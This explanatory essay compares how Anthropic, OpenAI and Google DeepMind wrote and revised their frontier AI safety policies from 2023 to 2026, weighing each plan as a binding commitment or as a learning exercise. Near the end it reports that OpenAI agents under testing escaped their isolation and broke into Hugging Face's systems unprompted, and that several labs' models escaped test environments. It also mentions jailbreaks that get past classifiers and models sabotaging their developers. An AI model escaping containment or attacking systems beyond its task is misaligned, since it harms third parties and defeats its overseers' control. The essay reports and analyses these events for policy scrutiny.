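# Are Published AI Safety Plans Better Judged as Commitments or as Learning Exercises?

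## What a published AI safety plan is and the two ways to judge it

A published AI safety plan is a public document in which an AI developer or researcher sets out how to handle the most serious risks from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the basic idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such company policy the same month. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write their own, and four more joined the agreement later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy.

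METR compared those twelve documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine of the companies set conditions for halting a model's release, eight set conditions for halting its development, and all twelve expected to revise their plans. Readers therefore have to decide how much weight to give the promises and how much to give the notice that they may change.

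### Three kinds of plan

The best-known kind of published AI safety plan is the frontier safety policy, a company's rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards they need. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI the Preparedness Framework. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR reviewed tracks three areas of danger and sets two capability thresholds in each, High and Critical. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. OpenAI will not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches Critical when it could, for example, help an expert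 develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A dated list of safety goals sets deadlines for pieces of work, unlike a frontier safety policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), begun in February 2026, is such a list. As of October 2026, Anthropic was aiming to publish a proposal on independent evaluators working inside AI companies by 15 December, automate some of its investigations of cyberattacks by 1 January 2027, and complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It hopes that stating the goals in public will act as a forcing function, which makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic classes these goals as "not hard commitments" but undertakes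 to grade itself on them in public. It has also accepted that falling short would reflect poorly on it, as the research organisation GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so even these non-binding goals have a little of a commitment's force.

Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), already lists several outcomes, all graded by the company itself. One goal was to develop an in-house method for getting past Anthropic's own biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic met this goal nearly three months early, with an automated system that matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It moved the deadline for a preliminary study of extreme security practices from May to September because it wanted the staff on other security work. It also retired a goal on keeping Claude's training in line with its published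 constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. That goal included a regular check on training data, which Anthropic stopped doing routinely after the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

Research plans are looser still. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how researchers at Google DeepMind hope to prevent severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. They list the beliefs on which the plan depends and the consequence of each, but give no timetable. They think such systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to current training methods. They also assume that AI's general abilities will not leap suddenly if the computing power and research effort behind them grow gradually. The plan relies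 heavily on this assumption, because it lets them test the plan on each generation of models and catch mistakes before the next. They ask readers to treat the approach as "exploratory".

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frontier safety policies are built around if-then commitments, which are pledges of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before going on". Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, worked through an example involving chemical and biological weapons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

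The developer begins by choosing a capability threshold. Karnofsky's is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person he has in mind has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise.

Next the developer has to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would give the model to one group of such people, withhold it from another, and see who managed to produce a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes. Some involve laboratory work on a harmless stand-in for the real pathogen. Far more often the test is a set of written questions about biology and chemistry, which are easier than producing a weapon. A model that does badly on them probably can't replace an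 expert adviser, but a good score doesn't show that it can. Because a good score is inconclusive, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting once the tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

In this example, the "then" half of the pledge allows the developer to release the model only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. It also requires the developer to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Either safeguard is little use alone, since anyone who steals the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse.

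If the safeguards are not ready, the developer does not release the model or, in Karnofsky's version, even keep it. In practice, this probably means stopping further development when the warning signs appear. A pledge to stop training or releasing models in these circumstances is a pause commitment. Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026. The pause commitment is the burdensome part of the scheme, but it also gave the scheme its broad appeal. People who thought the danger was close could expect a pause soon, while those who thought it was remote could expect developers to do little more than run some tests.

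A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. In 2023, METR suggested a remedy that came to be known as an escape clause, which lets a company loosen its own rules in stated circumstances. Under METR's proposal, a developer might continue if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. A company that met these conditions would be able to proceed with a dangerous model without breaking its commitments.

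### Why the authors expect to be wrong

A company that wants a safeguard ready when a model needs it has to choose the safeguard before the model exists. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Shah and colleagues call the same difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which researchers must prepare for severe risks before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would create them. They accept the dilemma because the alternative is to wait until the harm occurs.

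Anthropic had a small instance of this within a year. Its 2023 policy called for tests with a safety margin, so that they would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists where the company fell short in that first year. In one area, its tests had not been designed to establish the margin and its techniques could not predict it with any confidence, so the company relied on observation and rough estimates and revised the policy to say so. Anthropic had published a requirement that it did not yet know how to meet. That does not imply bad faith, and more such errors are likely in rules for models that are further off.

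### The two standards

Judging a plan as a commitment means treating it as a statement meant to bind later action, and asking whether the author kept it, who relied on it and what harm any breach caused. People rely on a plan when they act on the belief that its author will follow it, for example by taking a job at the company or dropping a demand for regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, applied this standard in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) when he complained that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. His complaint would stand even if the new policy were better than the old one.

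Judging a plan as a commitment requires clauses specific enough that a company could clearly break them, and many clauses are not. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collected researchers' criticisms of the early policies, and vagueness was prominent among them. For example, OpenAI's first framework depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Two reasonable observers could read that phrase differently, and then neither could show that the company had broken its commitment.

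Judging a plan as a learning exercise means asking whether its assumptions were explicit, whether anyone tested them, and whether the revisions followed the evidence. A plan can do well by this standard even if almost none of the original text remains. But frequent revision alone doesn't count in its favor, because a company may rewrite its rules every few months for reasons unrelated to what it has learned.

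Safety plans were meant from the beginning to be both commitments and learning exercises. METR wanted the adoption of a policy to be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave when scaling became too dangerous. On the same page, it hoped that companies would experiment with their policies and revise them quickly, as practice for later regulation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, recalls that one aim was to make companies hurry to build safeguards, which did not require ironclad pledges as long as falling short would be embarrassing. He also concedes that readers could easily take Anthropic's policy for a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

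### One clause, two verdicts

An invented case shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose a company publishes this clause: "We take a score above 60 per cent on our virology exam as a sign that a model could help a novice make a weapon. We will not release such a model until outside testers have tried for thirty days to get weapons advice out of it and failed." A year later a new model scores 70 per cent. The company recruits forty novices for harmless laboratory tasks and gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. Both groups get equally far. The company concludes that its exam measures book knowledge, replaces it with the laboratory trial, publishes the results and releases the model that week, without the thirty days of outside testing.

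The clause failed as a commitment because the company released the model it had said it would hold back. An engineer who joined because of the clause, or a legislator who let a bill drop because of it, relied on a commitment that the company didn't keep the first time it applied, and that is true however good the trial was. The clause did rather well as a learning exercise. The company had written down its assumption that a high score meant real help for an attacker, tested it, and changed the rule to reflect the result.

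The verdicts can also be reversed. Suppose the trial had instead shown that a model scoring only 50 helped novices a great deal, and the company had released it anyway because the clause allowed it. The company would have kept its commitment as written but ignored its most important finding.

### Who has a stake in the answer

The choice of standard matters most to people who must act on a plan before they can see how it turns out. Anthropic's employees, for example, have channels for reporting suspected breaches of its policy, which make sense only if the policy contains requirements that can be breached. Rival companies need to know whether a competitor's restraint will last, since that affects how much they would lose by holding back too, and Anthropic now makes some of its commitments conditional on other developers doing the same. Legislators have treated the voluntary policies as a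 trial run for regulation, and California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The public bears the risk but sees less than insiders do. Anthropic shares its complete Roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, but publishes only a redacted version.

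## How Anthropic rewrote its plan between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels; pause commitment; narrow escape clause; promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Flexible testing in place of fixed tests; wider escape clause; first threshold for AI research |
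| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Withdrawal of the promise to define the next level; new threshold for state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard for insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | End of the pause commitment; Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and commitments tied to rivals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
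| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on who sees Risk Reports and what they cover |

### Version 1.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no serious risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its 2023 models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave users little they could not find with a search engine. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level had its own safeguards for releasing models and protecting their weights.

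In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than the safeguards for their level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

A footnote contained a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close and AI would help to prevent it. A commercial rival with weak safeguards would not have qualified. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and argue its case in public as far as it could.

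Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models that far in the future would need, but it promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The pause commitment depended on that promise, because without a definition of ASL-4 there would be no standard for Anthropic to fall short of.

### Version 2.0 and the undefined fourth level

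In October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but changed much of how it would carry out that commitment. Version 1.0 of the plan had named particular tests in advance. The new version instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was well short of each capability threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because it had found that three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

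Some of these changes grew out of the policy's first year. In its review of that year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It had also replaced placeholder tasks named in the policy without updating the text. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

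Version 2.0 turned one of the original triggers for ASL-3 into a checkpoint. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 instead required further testing of such a model while Anthropic hurried to prepare stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 at the level it had first chosen. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

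The escape clause became much wider and no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic now said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

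Over two revisions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4. After the October rewrite, the policy still described the company as "currently working on defining" the thresholds that would call for ASL-4. The changelog for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes, none of which concerns the promise. Anthropic did not write that it had decided against keeping the commitment until the entry for version 2.1, in March 2025. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining a whole level at once added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its full list of thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards.

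That first happened two months later. In February 2026, when ASL-3 safeguards had been running for nine months, Anthropic still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

### A footnote in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which lists the kinds of attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state, whatever their skill. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

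Anthropic called the revision minor and defended it in its changelog. The danger that ASL-3 addresses in biology and chemistry comes from many people gaining access to a model without its filters. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. In AI research, the danger was that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which it could do without being stolen.

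The argument itself is reasonable, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in the week before it first had to meet it, and it has not published anything to show whether it would have passed under the old wording. Either a new finding or the approaching deadline could explain the edit.

Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out. The most important safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that read what users type and what the model writes and block dangerous material.

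By the following winter, Anthropic had the same doubt about its models' ability to do AI research. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating junior research work, but that ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

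With version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back its own models until it had made them acceptably safe, whatever other companies did. It now thinks of safety as a property of the whole industry. If one careful developer pauses while the rest go on, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment before facing the conflict it anticipated. It also describes the old policy as applying regardless of competitors, which slightly overstates the policy's strictness, because the escape clause in version 2.0 already allowed for a rival's carelessness.

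For each capability threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it recommends for every frontier developer. The two lists differ widely for AI systems that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems be able to argue strongly that well-funded attackers could not steal their models and that no employee, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and report the results publicly. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

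Anthropic kept some firm commitments. It will maintain protections at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 safeguards against models helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It still has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy, and still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. But it stopped listing required controls for future safety levels. Anthropic now says that a frontier developer should instead argue convincingly that its models are safe, by whatever means.

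Besides the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the main addition was the Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall danger from Anthropic's models, which the company must publish every three to six months. Anthropic must explain in each report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the chief executive. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for a competent reader to judge the conclusions.

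What remains of the pause commitment is in an appendix, and it now depends on competitors. Anthropic must delay development and deployment in two situations, and both concern models that cross the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
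- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation exists. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

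Against the charge of broken promises, Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite as a correction that experience had made necessary.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic published its reasons on the day version 3.0 took effect. The post is unusual among company documents because Anthropic compares each of its original hopes for the policy with what happened.

Anthropic counted three successes. The policy had pushed the company to build safeguards it might otherwise have put off, especially the classifiers. ASL-3 as a whole had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the business. Other developers and legislators had also taken up the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish such documents.

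Outsiders can check that those frameworks and laws exist, but Anthropic's role in bringing them about is less certain. METR was recommending the same kind of policy to the whole industry in September 2023. The post says both rivals followed "within a few months". That fits OpenAI, whose framework appeared in December 2023, better than Google DeepMind, which published its framework in May 2024.

The failure most relevant to if-then commitments concerned the thresholds themselves. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, which would give it evidence to present to governments and other companies. Instead, it found a "zone of ambiguity". Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could not show that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and such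 trials take so long that a more powerful model is out by the time they finish. The company could handle the uncertainty internally by applying the safeguards anyway, but it could hardly ask an entire industry to slow down on such inconclusive evidence.

Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little progress in the US federal government.

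The remaining difficulty was that a single company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The research institute RAND grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale, and the top level is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that this is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that it rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. It instead restructured the policy before its models reached those levels.

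Anthropic learned from running the policy that the tests were ambiguous, but it had already foreseen the limits on what one company can do. According to the post, Anthropic recognised in 2023 that it probably couldn't implement some later safeguards alone, and it hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

### The later revisions and the AI research threshold

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in under five months. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redrew the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat Anthropic had in mind, and refined the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

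Version 3.4 was still current in November. It requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions in a Risk Report, but Anthropic must show the complete text to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, as before. A report may now describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and several outside reviewers may each review part of it.

Anthropic had the most trouble with the AI research threshold, which it rewrote in both April and July. The worry is that AI systems might speed up the development of better AI systems, which would speed up development further, until every other danger in the policy arrived faster than anyone could prepare for it. Anthropic will count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also count the threshold as met if it observes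 or expects AI to be improving at double the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the change and further acceleration likely.

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that "double" refers to the rate of progress, after readers found that the wording of version 3.0 could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. Its effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two, so a developer moving at double the rate must achieve roughly 81-fold growth in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive is easier, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

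The July revision dealt with the case where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its former speed without the tools but stayed level with them, AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since steady progress gives no particular reason to expect a runaway. Its baseline is therefore the higher of two rates: the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

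### Crossing the threshold

Anthropic soon used the revised clause. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, published its findings on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold by that date. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".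 METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. "Less than two" correctly describes 1.97, but a reader would take it to mean that Anthropic was some way below the threshold.

METR did not claim that Anthropic had certainly crossed the line in July. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, covered the following months. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of the estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most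 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared the public report with the wording of the policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to warn investors about risks to its business. Zinner traced how its account of the threshold changed from one filing to the next. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it reported in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had determined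 the threshold was met. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the technical report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets the company act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is reasonable, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research that produced it is already over. But relying on expected doublings also makes the finding hard to check. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or publish its forecasts for them, and METR lists such forecasts among the material it could not share. Zinner found no announcement of the finding in Anthropic's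 newsroom or on its policy page.

Crossing the threshold triggered Anthropic's own plans for security projects, record-keeping, alignment tests and public reports, but did not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was holding back some of its work. News reports ran several measures together, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, attached the length of one to another. Anthropic had taken three separate steps:

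- It put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse, which were not yet at the standard it thought more capable models needed. This pause had no fixed length.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

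The delay did not affect models already on sale. Amodei said the main reasons for delaying the pretraining were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. Johnson quotes him as saying that Anthropic would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment and related projects.

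Anthropic chose the delay, which its policy did not require, using the freedom it had spelled out in version 3.1. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards a law he wants. The conditions for a required delay also appear not to have been met. Anthropic would have needed either clear evidence that no competitor was near a comparable model or strong evidence that all such competitors had their risks under control. Amodei himself wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Strong evidence of control would have been hard to find after a summer in which, as Johnson reports, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped from their test environments.

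Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" in so close a race. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The median estimate was that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expected a larger effect from an experiment that Amodei announced in the same essay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

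## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote theirs

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025. It announced another rewrite in August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems and a new model came close to the framework's highest threshold. Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

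### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI planned to grade every model twice in each category, on a scale from low to critical. It would first grade a version without safeguards, tuned to bring out its worst abilities, and then grade the model with its safeguards in place. Based on the second grades, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category, and could go on developing it only if it scored high or lower.

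Anyone who saw the grades could check whether OpenAI had followed the rule. The grades themselves were less reliable, because they depended on thresholds that OpenAI called "speculative". OpenAI's procedures also included monthly reports from a Preparedness team, audits by independent outsiders, and safety drills, which it recommended holding at least once a year. The chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, which the board could reverse.

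OpenAI also worked through a hypothetical case that closely resembled what later happened in 2026. In the example, staff forecast that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training it until safeguards can reduce the risk to the high level, tightens security against theft, and asks outside auditors to confirm that the safeguards work before further development brings the model to the critical level.

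### The April 2025 rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced most of this.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Rule for release | Medium or lower with safeguards in place | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
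| Rule for further development | High or lower with safeguards in place | A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI halts until it has specified a Critical standard |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the grades | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and can find it |
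| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | Given low priority, in favour of continuous adversarial testing |

The release rule changed less than it appears to in the table. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its grade down, and restricting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard. OpenAI has now dropped the second grade, which came from rerunning the same tests on a model with its safeguards on, and called that method a "flawed approach". The criticism is fair, because a model can refuse every question in a test and still answer a user who finds a way around the refusals. OpenAI replaced the second grade with a Safeguards Report, in which staff describe each way that harm could occur and the evidence that a safeguard prevents it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk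 is small enough.

That is a better way to examine a safeguard, but it gives outsiders no fixed standard to check against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, approved of the measures OpenAI listed against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

OpenAI rewrote some thresholds too. In 2023 a model was rated Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The old threshold was almost impossible to meet, so the change made the plan stricter. Under both versions, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. In biology, OpenAI loosened its thresholds. Helping an expert develop any novel threat had been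 enough for a High rating, but the new version mentions novel threats only at the Critical level, where they must be highly dangerous.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework drew the clearest objection. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It said persuasion did not fit a framework meant for severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to handle much of the problem, but not that this excused OpenAI. He noted that OpenAI had earlier defined critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. If a model could do that, it is hard to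 see why the harm would stay below OpenAI's limit. OpenAI might reasonably have doubted that such a model was coming, but it could have kept persuasion among its new Research Categories, as it did with nuclear weapons.

### The clause about rivals

The new framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

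Fortune (2025) compared this clause with the old limit of "medium risk" and reported that OpenAI might now release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already done so. That comparison overstates the change, because the old limit applied to a model with its safeguards in place, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them. The clause still matters because it ties the minimum to someone else's conduct, and being more careful than the least careful developer may not require much care.

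The framework also lets OpenAI take rivals into account in a second way, which has attracted less notice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk already coming from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce when that risk changes a decision.

Two months before the rewrite, OpenAI cited the December 2023 framework in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reported progress on the promises it had made at international summits. Anyone who was reassured by that report was relying on rules that OpenAI was about to replace.

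### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so the test would show their full ability. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

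OpenAI had anticipated this kind of danger. In the cybersecurity section of its 2025 framework, it warned that models able to bypass isolation or monitoring could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But the resulting rules were mostly about release. For a model with High cyber abilities, the framework required protection against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", a term OpenAI did not define. It is not clear that a test with the safeguards deliberately reduced counts as deployment.

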